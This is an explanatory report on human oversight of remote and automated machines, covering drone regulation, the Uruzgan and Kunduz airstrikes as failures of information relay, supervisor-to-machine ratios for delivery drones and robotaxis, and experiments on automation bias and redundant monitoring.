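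An operator that rents satellite capacity from a third party usually cannot inspect or repair the satellite, and an outage could cut off many aircraft at once. The supplier may also be in a different country from the operator, so it is not obvious which regulator should check its work. A group that Diotalevi helped to lead met to set out what each state and company is responsible for, and found several areas where states need more guidance. In the summer of 2026, ICAO's *Air Navigation Work Programme* still listed work on link suppliers, handovers between control stations and managing contingencies.

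The US FAA has handled large drones through individual authorisations. The authorisation for the 2006 border flights specified a lost-link plan and required the pilot to tell controllers what the aircraft would do. After the Nogales crash, the NTSB recommended that pilots and controllers meet regularly in person to go over such plans. It also asked the FAA to apply its ordinary emergency procedures to unmanned aircraft. The manager of the local control centre had not regarded the crash as an aircraft accident because nobody was on board.

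According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, most small commercial drones have to stay within their operator's sight, which limits how far one can stray after losing its link. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, to allow routine flights beyond that range. The proposal would also regulate outside companies that provide services to such flights, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule* (2026). Operators would have to report any loss of control, unplanned landing or failure of an automated data service, according to the firm's *Landmark proposed rule may open American skies to expanded commercial drone deployments*. These reports could begin to provide a record of lost links that ended safely, which accident investigations lack.

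Those duties are not yet in force. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by law.

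## What happens to a warning as it passes through several people?

People made every decision in the two American air strikes examined here. In Uruzgan, a crew in Nevada flew a Predator drone by remote control, and crewed helicopters carried out the attack. In Kunduz, a crewed gunship carried out the attack. The strikes are therefore evidence about chains of supervision, but not about machines that choose their own targets. In both cases, the officer who authorised the attack relied on other people's descriptions of the target, while others in the chain had information that might have stopped the attack.

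### From Florida to Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were waiting to search Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, when aircraft spotted vehicles about 5.5 kilometres to the north. The passengers were civilians travelling together for safety through Taliban territory, including students, shopkeepers, men hoping to find work in Iran and families with children. The troops had intercepted radio messages suggesting that the Taliban were gathering to attack, and their commander suspected that the vehicles were part of the build-up. This account mostly follows Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory that draws on the military's investigation file.

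Information about the vehicles reached the ground commander in four steps:

1. Video analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida watched the Predator's downlink and typed what they saw into a chat room.
2. At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, the drone crew's mission coordinator read the messages aloud to the pilot and the sensor operator.
3. The pilot decided what to tell an air controller in Khod by radio.
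4. The controller told the ground commander, who could order a strike.

The analysts could not contact the controller directly, and the controller could not read the chat room. Whatever the pilot left out or reworded stayed that way by the time it reached Khod:

| Time | What the analysts typed | What the pilot told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | A possible weapon on a man in a truck | "Possible rifle" |
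| 05:38 | Two children beside a vehicle | "Two possible children" |
| 05:40 to 05:41 | A man helping a child into a vehicle | "Potential use of human shields" |
| From 07:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving and are "too far away" to be flanking the troops | Nothing about this assessment |
| After 07:30 | 21 men, no women and two possible children, later corrected to one adolescent | The same figures, plus the crew's own estimate of "early teens" |

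The crew did not believe the first reports of children. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. The pilot later told investigators that the crew added "possible" when it was unsure of an analyst's report. This combined the analysts' report with the crew's doubt, so the controller could not tell whether the analysts were unsure, or whether they were sure and the crew disagreed.

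The original wording is in some doubt. The intelligence sergeant who read the chat log to investigators later maintained that the analysts had called everything "possible," but the word was not in the messages as read out.

The crew reported human shields without consulting the analysts, after seeing what looked like a scuffle in the back of a pickup truck. The phrase could have made a commander more reluctant to fire, since it means innocent people are on board, but it also implies that the people with them are fighters. When the controller later asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers, the sensor operator guessed that they were about 12, again without asking the analysts. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon "is just as dangerous."

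### How a suspicion hardened

The crew explained away evidence that the men were not hostile. When it saw few weapons, it supposed that the men had hidden them in their clothes or left them in the vehicles. This reasoning is inconsistent with Bayes' rule, because if seeing a weapon makes an attack more likely, not seeing one must make it less likely, even if only slightly. A crew that counts both as signs of hostility cannot learn whether the men are hostile by looking for weapons.

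The passengers also stopped for dawn prayers, which the crew took as a sign that they were Taliban. The lead analyst found this suspicious too, because analysts learned in training that fighters pray before an attack. But devout Muslims who are not fighters also pray at dawn, so the prayers were very weak evidence that the passengers were fighters.

A message going the other way lost its qualification entirely. The ground commander had asked for an "AirTIC," an informal term for sending aircraft in case a fight broke out. "TIC" stands for "troops in contact," meaning soldiers are already fighting. By 06:01 the helicopters' base had logged the request as a TIC. The lieutenant leading the two helicopters then radioed that they were responding to trucks with "heavy weapons," which the drone crew had never identified. One helicopter pilot believed the troops were about to be overrun.

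Two fast jets also responded, although the ground commander had asked for helicopters. After the jets flew over, the vehicles turned west. At 07:08 the controller told the pilot that the vehicles were either trying to flank the troops or avoiding contact. The analysts thought the vehicles were leaving and said so twice in the chat room. The mission coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell, and later mentioned the possibility to the rest of the crew, but nobody told the controller.

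The pilot defended the crew's attention to the flanking theory as "the most conservative call," because it protected the soldiers on the ground. An officer on the investigating team understood "conservative" to mean not firing. The pilot was worried about failing to stop an attack, while the officer was worried about killing people who were not attacking. A relay who worries mainly about one of these mistakes can filter messages in good faith and still mislead the person who has to weigh both.

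### The command post with the live video

A special forces command post at Kandahar Air Field had the Predator's video on a large screen all night and also received the analysts' messages. The captain on duty had been in the job for three weeks and had little training for it. All three more senior officers were asleep, and the captain saw no need to wake them. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, called this "a pretty passive kind of watching." Nobody made an entry in the mission log for two hours after 05:36.

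The day shift did better. Soon after 08:00 a military lawyer asked how far the vehicles were from the troops, and a colleague measured 12.8 kilometres. The lawyer saw no hostile act or intent in the video and advised against a strike. The command post then decided to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

The ground commander knew nothing about this plan. To reach the commander, the command post had to type a message to the drone crew in Nevada. The crew's pilot would then radio the controller, who would ask the commander to switch on a satellite phone. Meanwhile, the commander had received reports of a second Taliban group to the south and concluded that the troops were being surrounded. The commander said they told Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30 that a strike was coming. The officer in charge of the day shift insisted the command post would have stopped the strike if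 it had known. The available transcripts of the commander's reports end at 06:50, so they cannot show whether the commander gave this warning.

People in the chain also had very different ideas of how urgent the situation was. The ground commander thought the vehicles could arrive in 15 to 20 minutes, while one of the helicopter pilots thought it would take about three hours. A colonel at Bagram, who pressed Kandahar to strike, believed the vehicles were still approaching Khod but had not looked at a map.

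The controller cleared the helicopters to attack at 08:43. By then the vehicles were about 15 kilometres from the troops, nearly three times as far as when aircraft first spotted them. The analysts did not know that the crew had not passed on their assessment, and they were astonished to see the first vehicle hit.

The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The exact death toll is still unclear, but the US Army made 23 compensation payments to families of those killed.

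### Kunduz, 2015: a hospital that headquarters knew about

The people watching the target in Kunduz did not know what it was, although others did. It was a trauma centre run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders, and the Pentagon had listed it as a protected site since October 2014. After the Taliban captured Kunduz in late September 2015, MSF sent the location to NATO's headquarters in Kabul again. At least 35 people in several headquarters received the coordinates by email before the airstrike. These details come from U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2015), by Major General William Hickman.

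On the night of 2 October, American special forces were defending a police compound in the city. Their Afghan partners planned to clear a building belonging to the Afghan intelligence service, about 500 metres away, and asked for air support. The ground commander and the air controller could not see the building, and their description of it came from an Afghan officer through an interpreter.

The gunship had left Bagram 69 minutes early, without a briefing or a chart of protected sites, because the troops were under attack. Headquarters emailed the hospital's location to the aircraft, but the message had not arrived when the aircraft's data link failed at 21:09. Nobody at headquarters checked whether the crew had received the message, and nobody there tried to send it another way, such as by voice. The controller had a device for receiving the gunship's video, but not enough batteries to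 run it.

The crew also had trouble finding the target. The aircraft had moved to a wider orbit to avoid a threat from the ground, which made its sensors less accurate, and the coordinates the controller sent appeared to lead to an empty field. The crew looked for a large compound nearby and found the hospital, about 300 metres from that spot.

Later, the gunship moved directly overhead, and one of its sensor operators entered the coordinates again. This time the sensor pointed at the intelligence service's building. The operator described it to the crew and asked to be "100% sure" of the target before anyone declared people hostile. The navigator said "Copy," and the pilot did not respond. The operator's warning was probably the best chance to prevent the strike, but the navigator then told the controller only about the empty field, leaving out that the same coordinates now led to a different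 compound.

### When two people confirm each other's mistake

The crew asked for a description instead of checking the coordinates. The controller said that the target had an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, which the crew took as a match. But Hickman's team noted that the description fitted a typical built-up area in Afghanistan, so a match was weak evidence.

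The crew reported nine men in the compound. The controller replied almost at once that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine were "hostile." The crew had seen people walking about and sitting down, and could not see any weapons, but did not tell the controller this. Later, talking among themselves, the crew described the hospital as an enemy command centre that the controller had already confirmed was hostile.

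The ground commander, in turn, thought that the crew's reports matched the Afghan description. Each side believed that the other had independent evidence. As an invented example, suppose a compound has a 20% chance of being the right target. An Afghan report that is four times as likely if the compound is the right target as if it is not raises the chance to 50%. If the crew repeats that report and the commander treats it as a second, equally strong source, the chance appears to rise to 80%. The commander's estimate should stay at 50%, because the repeated report adds no new evidence.

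The commander also believed the Afghan convoy was under fire near the target. The convoy was about nine kilometres away, and the gunship's crew could see it on their sensors. At 02:02 the controller asked the crew to attack.

### How long the hospital's calls took

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:07 | A crew member radios the target's coordinates to headquarters. Nobody acknowledges or plots them |
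| 02:08 | The gunship opens fire |
| 02:19 | MSF phones the special operations task force at Bagram |
| Soon after | The task force asks the crew for its coordinates, and then whether it has hit the trauma centre |
| 02:33 | An officer tells the task force's operations centre that the gunship is hitting the trauma centre |
| 02:37 | The gunship fires its last round at the hospital |
| 02:38 | The controller tells the crew to cease fire |

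If headquarters had compared the coordinates with its list of protected sites at 02:07, it would have had about a minute to stop the attack. The officer who sent the coordinates used the wrong radio procedure, which may be partly why no reply came, but the crew opened fire without waiting for one.

The first phone call should have stopped the attack, at least until somebody could compare the locations. But the task force assumed that the gunship was firing at a target north of the hospital. It asked whether the trauma centre had been damaged, and the crew answered that all its fire had landed in and around a T-shaped building, which neither side realised was the trauma centre.

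An officer matched the locations 14 minutes after the call, and the order to cease fire reached the crew five minutes later. (Another finding in U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's report puts the match at 02:25, which would mean that identifying the hospital took six minutes and stopping the attack took 13.) Part of the delay after the match was avoidable. The task force had just been talking to the crew, but instead of ordering them to stop, it phoned the ground commander, who told the controller, who radioed the gunship.

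By then the gunship had fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes. The order may have made little difference, because the last round had hit the hospital a minute earlier. But it did stop the crew from firing one more round at the building, which was left in a gun and which the controller had been about to let them fire.

In November 2015, Hickman's report listed 30 dead and 37 wounded, with seven of the dead not yet identified. MSF later raised the number of dead to 42. The hospital had treated wounded Taliban fighters, whom the laws of war protect as patients, and the investigation found that nobody was committing hostile acts from the hospital.

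### More backups, fewer parallel systems

General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, approved a recommendation that units adopt a plan with a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency means of communication, and that they remove "unnecessary and parallel redundancy" from their command systems. These two instructions may appear to contradict each other.

A backup link gives the same message another way to get through. After the gunship's data link failed, for example, headquarters could have read the hospital's coordinates over the radio and had the crew repeat them. But parallel command systems can leave different headquarters looking at different pictures of the same operation. The task force thought the Afghans were going to a prison in southern Kunduz, so it had a Predator watch that prison. This second aircraft had working video, but it didn't help because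 it was watching the wrong building.

A backup also helps only if somebody notices that the first link has failed and switches to the second. Hickman found that none of the headquarters did this that night. Each knew, or could have found out, that it no longer had the gunship's video.

### Three ways to lose a warning

The simplest problem is loss of detail, which the earlier calculation with two relays represents. The controller could hear nothing about the second compound even if the navigator had no opinion about it. Requiring people to acknowledge important messages helps prevent this.

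Acknowledgement does not help when a relay adds their own interpretation. If the controller in Khod had repeated "two possible children," the pilot would have confirmed it, and the analysts' original wording would still have been missing. It would be better for the relay to pass on the original report and add any doubts separately, for example by saying, "The analysts report two children, but we cannot see them." The commander could then weigh the analysts' close examination of the video against the crew's quicker look.

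Some words carry an interpretation. McHale recommended that the military stop using "military-aged male" because it had come to imply that any such man was a fighter. Army guidance written after the strike similarly warned about "flanking," which can suggest hostile intent without good evidence.

The third problem is that people assume someone else is checking, which can happen even if every message arrives unaltered. In Kunduz, the controller referred to the target as the one "that your sensor is on right now." Hickman concluded that this made the crew think the controller could see it on video. The crew had reason to think that someone on the ground had checked the target, while the ground commander relied on the crew. At Kandahar in 2010, the officer responsible for air support thought the helicopters were there for a possible battle at Khod, and so did not expect them to attack the vehicles.

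The remedy is to specify who must check and what they must compare. For Kunduz, one officer could be required to compare the target's coordinates with the list of protected sites, and the crew could be barred from firing until that officer answers. Troops in immediate danger would need an exception. Adding more observers may not help, as experiments on shared responsibility suggest. During the Uruzgan operation, the analysts' commander in Florida doubled every position, but the extra analysts still had to go through the same pilot.

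### Individuals or the system?

McHale blamed both the command posts, which had failed to give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were not a threat, and the drone crew, whose reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional," according to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*. General Stanley McChrystal, who then led NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four senior and two junior officers. He also ordered a review of training and asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reported.

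*US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident* (2010) described the failures more broadly, listing problems with communication, experience and decision-making among ground units, aircraft and operations centres, with the drone crew as one contributor. The Air Force's own investigation concluded that the pilot had acted responsibly by reporting the vehicles' positions and leaving the commander to decide whether they were flanking or evading. But Geographical Imaginations points out that the commander made that decision without knowing that the analysts disagreed.

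Even so, their assessment might not have changed the outcome. The controller had already considered that the vehicles might be avoiding contact, and by 08:06 was waiting for them to turn back towards Khod. The lawyer's advice from Kandahar was more likely to prevent the strike, because the command post had a specific alternative and more authority than an analyst, but nobody there had a quick way to tell the ground commander about it. This supports blaming the system, though the officers who said they would have stopped the strike had reason to say so afterwards.

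The case against individuals is stronger in Kunduz. The crew had time to ask again, since it watched the hospital for 68 minutes, had recently refuelled, and could see that the convoy was in no danger. Hickman found that the ground commander had wilfully broken the rules on the use of force and had given an implausible account of the decision. The final recommendations named 16 people whom the military should consider disciplining.

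Hickman also blamed "leadership failures at many levels" and described how headquarters had approved the operation without properly assessing its risks. Campbell accepted some of these general findings, including the lack of effective risk management, but rejected others as unrelated to the "proximate cause" of the strike. That test gives more weight to causes close to the moment of firing. Although reasonable for deciding whom to discipline, it is a poor guide to what needs repair, because an unconfirmed email or a missing battery may do no harm until somebody else makes a mistake.

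The radio to the controller was working, so broken equipment does not explain why the navigator left out the sensor operator's discovery. But the crew would have had another chance to avoid the mistake if it had carried the list of protected sites, and so would headquarters if it had seen the video. Punishing the navigator would not have given the crew the list or headquarters the video.

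## How many machines can one person supervise?

A Reaper needs a pilot and a sensor operator, and in Uruzgan and Kunduz several headquarters were overseeing a few aircraft. But companies that run delivery drones and driverless cars want one person to supervise many machines. How many that person can manage depends on how often the machines need help and how long that help takes.

### Neglect time and interaction time

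In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a simple robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. It travels in the direction its user sets and stops when it reaches an obstacle. Its neglect time is how long it performs acceptably unattended, which here means how long it travels before stopping. Its interaction time is how long it then needs the user's attention before it can continue alone.

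Suppose that a machine has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds. It takes up 15 seconds of the supervisor's time in every 75, or one-fifth, so one person can supervise five such machines. Olsen and Goodrich call this number the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

In the example, four machines (60 ÷ 15) can run unattended while the supervisor helps a fifth, which is the "+ 1".

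Interaction time is hard to measure because much of it is spent thinking. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving someone more robots than they can handle and counting, at intervals, how many are performing acceptably. The average count is the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use the formula to calculate the interaction effort. If five robots are active on average and each has a neglect time of 60 seconds, the interaction time must be 15 seconds.

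A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Slowing the robot down would lengthen it, because the robot would take longer to reach the next obstacle, but it would also get less done. The supervisor also has to know when performance has become unacceptable. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. A supervisor who sees only its speed would leave it alone for too long.

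### Adding the wait

A fan-out of five is possible only if the machines take turns perfectly and the supervisor never rests. In practice, two machines may need help at once, or the supervisor may not notice that one needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time to the formula (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones):

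fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each machine waits 15 seconds per interaction, the fan-out falls from five to three, since 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3.

Waits of this length can arise from chance alone. Suppose that the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages of 60 and 15 seconds, following exponential distributions. Queueing theory then gives these results for a supervisor who notices every request immediately:

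| Machines | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 7 seconds |
| 4 | 69% | 12 seconds |
| 5 | 80% | 19 seconds |
| 8 | 97% | 49 seconds |

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly when people were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the limit would be about four machines. The formula gives a more cautious answer of three because it counts all waiting as if that used up the supervisor's time, even though a supervisor whose machines are queueing is already busy with one of them. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula's answer as an upper limit on what a person can manage, not an exact prediction.

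### Twelve people with four drones each

Cummings and Mitchell also ran an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine participants had some experience as pilots, but none had operated a real drone. The drones followed their routes by themselves, while the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened and answered questions from a simulated commander. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one requiring seven changes of plan and the other 13.

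On average, the drones waited 264 seconds for a participant to notice a problem, 82 seconds while the participant worked on a solution, and 35 seconds in a queue. These figures appear to be totals for a session. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only if the participant was not busy. Some participants left a drone circling because they forgot to fire at a target, and some let a drone fly into a threatened area. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

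Each participant used one of four displays. The simplest was a table, and another showed the same information as a timeline. A third also predicted busy periods and suggested how to avoid them. Participants became so absorbed in using these suggestions to improve the future schedule that they missed current problems and then faced long queues.

The fourth display armed and fired weapons automatically unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. This was meant to relieve participants of routine work, but they still missed problems. Waiting reduced the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% with this display, and by up to 67% with others.

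Only three people used each display, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so these percentages are rough. The finding that most waiting came from unnoticed problems is more reliable because it is based on data from all 12 participants.

A supervisor who turns to a drone they have not been watching must also work out what it is doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure how long this took, because their software recorded when a participant selected a drone but not when the participant understood its situation. If the 15 seconds in the earlier example left out 10 seconds of reorientation, the fan-out would fall from 5 to 3.4, even without any waiting.

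Better automation can free a supervisor's attention. In an experiment by Crandall that Olsen and Goodrich describe, people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot remotely. With the more autonomous of two control schemes, they did much more arithmetic and drove slightly better. But the experiment had very few participants, and each had only one robot. The number of machines one person can supervise depends heavily on the task and the automation. In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, it ranged from one to 12 for aircraft and one to eight for ground vehicles.

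### Delivery drones and Part 108

Some delivery companies already have one pilot oversee several drones. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven drone operators with certificates under Part 135, the rules for charter companies and other small commercial carriers. Part 108, the proposed rule for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, would create a separate way to authorize such operations.

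Part 108 is still under White House review, so its terms may change. According to CSIS, the FAA reopened parts of it for comment in January, but those parts covered which aircraft must give way and how aircraft detect one another, not how many drones one person may supervise.

The proposal replaces the pilot with two roles. An operations supervisor is responsible for the safety of the whole operation, and a flight coordinator watches individual flights and intervenes when necessary. Neither needs a pilot certificate, but both must pass background checks, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). AirData, a drone software company, says each coordinator may oversee several aircraft.

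Published summaries differ on whether every flight needs a coordinator. Holland & Knight says a supervisor and a coordinator must oversee each operation, while SkyTrade says in a guide that a coordinator is needed only if the manufacturer's instructions require one. If SkyTrade is right, a manufacturer could decide that nobody has to watch its drones, and there would be no obvious limit on the number of drones per supervisor.

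The proposal is clearer about who is responsible. Pilot Institute quotes the FAA as calling the operations supervisor "the final authority" on the safe operation of all the company's drones. But a supervisor responsible for a hundred flights may know little about any one of them. The coordinator is more likely to notice a problem in time, so the two would need a quick way to reach each other.

### Remote help for driverless cars

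Driverless cars are much more autonomous than a Reaper. They steer, brake and choose their own path, and a remote worker mainly answers queries sent when the software can't confidently determine, for example, whether a road is closed or how to get around an obstacle.

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026), published in February. That is about 43 cars per assistant. The cars were providing more than 400,000 rides a week, so each hour of an assistant's time supported about 34 rides. The ratio of cars to assistants may have changed since then. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October.

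Waymo's assistants wait in a shared pool, answer a request from whichever car needs help, and return to the pool, so the ratio does not mean that each assistant continuously monitors 43 cars. If each request took 30 seconds, the fan-out formula would give 43 cars per person only if each car ran for at least 21 minutes between requests.

Nobody outside the companies can check whether the cars do so. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote workers helped their vehicles, and none would say, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The companies disclosed more about latency. Reported average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no latency figures.

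These delays matter less than they would for someone steering the car. Most of the companies do not allow remote driving, though Tesla lets its staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. A vehicle that gets no answer should still be able to reach a safe place. Aurora (2026), for example, told Markey that its driverless trucks would pull safely off the freeway. Waymo wrote to Markey that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the assistant's review of the request. That is many times longer than the delay in the link, and it could grow if too many cars needed help at once.

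### When every machine asks at once

Average workloads are misleading if one event can make many machines need help at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and that each request takes 30 seconds. On average, only 25 of 70 assistants are busy, so a car rarely has to wait. Then a power cut makes 1,000 cars ask at the same moment. The assistants need about seven minutes to answer them all. But these requests add only 1.4% to the day's total of 72,000, so the daily average would barely change.

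In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent requests for a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The requests came in faster than the assistants could answer, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had the cars park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

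Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stopping to ask for help is reasonable for one car, but the company had to plan for many cars doing it at once. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, said the episode showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

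A commentary from Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if each assistant deals with one car at a time. Fan-out formulas also assume that the machines are independent, so helping one doesn't affect the others.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively." This should reduce requests in the next blackout, but it also removes some human checks when the streets are unusually dangerous. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the assistants corrected the cars. Markey asked for the share of requests in which human input changed a car's plan, but Waymo treated that figure as confidential.

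### Does reliable automation justify higher ratios?

The companies argue that as their machines improve, each person can support more of them. Waymo told Markey that its cars were making fewer requests per mile and that staffing would change accordingly. Over their first 127 million miles, its cars had been in 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by 2026, because its cars had become better at avoiding them.

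This argument is sound for routine requests. If neglect time rises from one minute to ten and interaction time remains 15 seconds, fan-out rises from five to 41. But the machines learn to handle easy problems first, so the remaining requests may be harder and take longer. A ten-minute emergency with one of the 41 machines would be long enough for each of the other 40 to need help, with nobody free to answer.

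A shared pool of assistants largely solves that problem. If one of 70 assistants spends ten minutes on a collision, the other 69 are still available. Waymo also has a specialist team for collisions and other emergencies. But a pool helps much less when one event affects the whole fleet, as in San Francisco.

A pool also makes it more likely that the person who answers knows nothing about the car's situation. According to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies had all told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The case shows that a quick answer can be worse than none, though it does not show that the assistant was overworked or saw an outdated picture.

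For these reasons, the worst plausible surge is a better basis for staffing than the average workload. A company can also reduce the number of machines that need supervision, so it may not need enough people to answer every car at once. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available or brings in more staff. This works best if the company acts before a backlog forms, because cars that stop in traffic can block ambulances and one another.

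The right ratio of machines to people also depends on what a machine can safely do while it waits for help. A car can often pull over and stay there for an hour. A delivery drone can hover only until its battery runs low, and a Reaper has to keep flying. A company that moved from cars to aircraft could not assume that the same ratio would be safe, even if the aircraft needed help just as rarely.

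## Do extra overseers and backup links make oversight stronger?

Companies with large fleets assign one supervisor to many machines, but organisations often give a dangerous machine more supervision than it strictly needs, so that one failure is not enough to cause an accident. Engineers call this redundancy. In remote supervision, it can mean a spare link, a spare control station or a second person who checks.

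A spare link lets commands reach the machine if the first link breaks, but it also carries mistaken commands. A spare control station lets a crew carry on if the first station loses power or its screens freeze. But it has its own levers and stored settings, which is how a backup crew came to reverse a Reaper's propeller in 2015. A second person can catch a mistaken belief, which spare equipment can't do, but people who know they have a backup may work differently because of it.

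### The arithmetic of extra checkers

Suppose three people check a machine's work and each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, meaning that one person missing a fault doesn't make the others more likely to miss it, only 0.1% of faults get past all three (10% × 10% × 10%), so three ordinary checkers can catch more faults than one excellent checker.

Now suppose half of each person's misses come from one shared cause, such as a frozen picture that all three are watching. All three then miss the same 5% of faults. They rarely all miss any of the others, so together they miss about 5%, fifty times as many as before.

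| Checkers | Faults that all miss, if misses are independent | Faults that all miss, if half of each person's misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

When checkers share a cause of error, a second checker is still worth having, but a third adds almost nothing, and no number of checkers can bring the miss rate below 5%. Fixing the picture they all see would be much better, because two checkers without the shared cause would miss less than 0.3%.

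People may also put in less effort when they know somebody else is checking. If a lone checker catches 90% of faults but each of two catches only 70%, and their misses are independent, the pair misses 9% (30% × 30%), barely less than the 10% one person misses. If half of each checker's misses instead come from a shared cause, the pair misses nearly 18%, which is worse than having one checker.

These figures apply when one objection is enough to stop the machine. If both people have to object, two independent checkers who each catch 90% of faults will fail to stop 19% of them. Requiring both objections does reduce false alarms. If each person wrongly objects to 5% of sound actions, the pair will stop nearly 10% of them when one objection is enough, but only 0.25% when both must object.

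### Do two people catch more than one?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. This bias can cause two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the automation's bad advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

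*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes an experiment in which 80 students each worked alone. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that prompted them to press a button, but it gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of six false prompts, although they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. The aid still helped overall, as students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

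A second experiment tested whether a partner would prevent these mistakes. Skitka's team formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews and gave them all the aid. In each pair, the "pilot" pressed the buttons and the "co-pilot" helped to monitor while working through multiplication problems. Crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six chances for each. Neither having a partner nor displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made a significant difference to either kind of error. Teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.6, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but did not significantly reduce omission errors.

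The co-pilots were doing arithmetic, which may have kept them from helping much. The experiment did not record how often each person looked at the gauges, so it cannot show whether the co-pilots made less effort or were too busy.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, directly measured how often people check automation. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their tasks was to monitor an automated system, whose diagnoses they could check by opening two raw readings. Some believed they alone were responsible for this task, while others believed they shared it with the person at the next desk. Participants working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses. Those with a partner checked only 85 each, and each pair covered 125 between them.

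Psychologists call this reduction in effort social loafing. Cymek and colleagues go too far in concluding that it can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. Pairs checked 125 diagnoses and lone participants 112, which reduced the number left unchecked from 32 to 19. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment this small could easily fail to confirm a real improvement of that size. Two people who each checked as much as a lone participant, and chose what to check independently, would have covered about 137 diagnoses, so loafing seems to have removed about half of the expected gain. Most of the pairs' advantage also disappeared after the first eight minutes, as lone participants began to check more and those with partners slightly less.

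Two earlier experiments, by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and Manzey and colleagues in 2013, also found that people who believed they had a partner checked less and were more likely to miss failures. But according to Cymek and colleagues, people working alone in those studies did so well that pairs had little room to do better.

Cymek then tested a remedy in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). In pairs that expected the experimenters to evaluate only their joint performance, members found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and together they did no better than one person. Members of other pairs expected individual feedback. They worked about as hard as people working alone, and as pairs they did better. An employer could do the same cheaply by recording who checked what and telling each person how they did.

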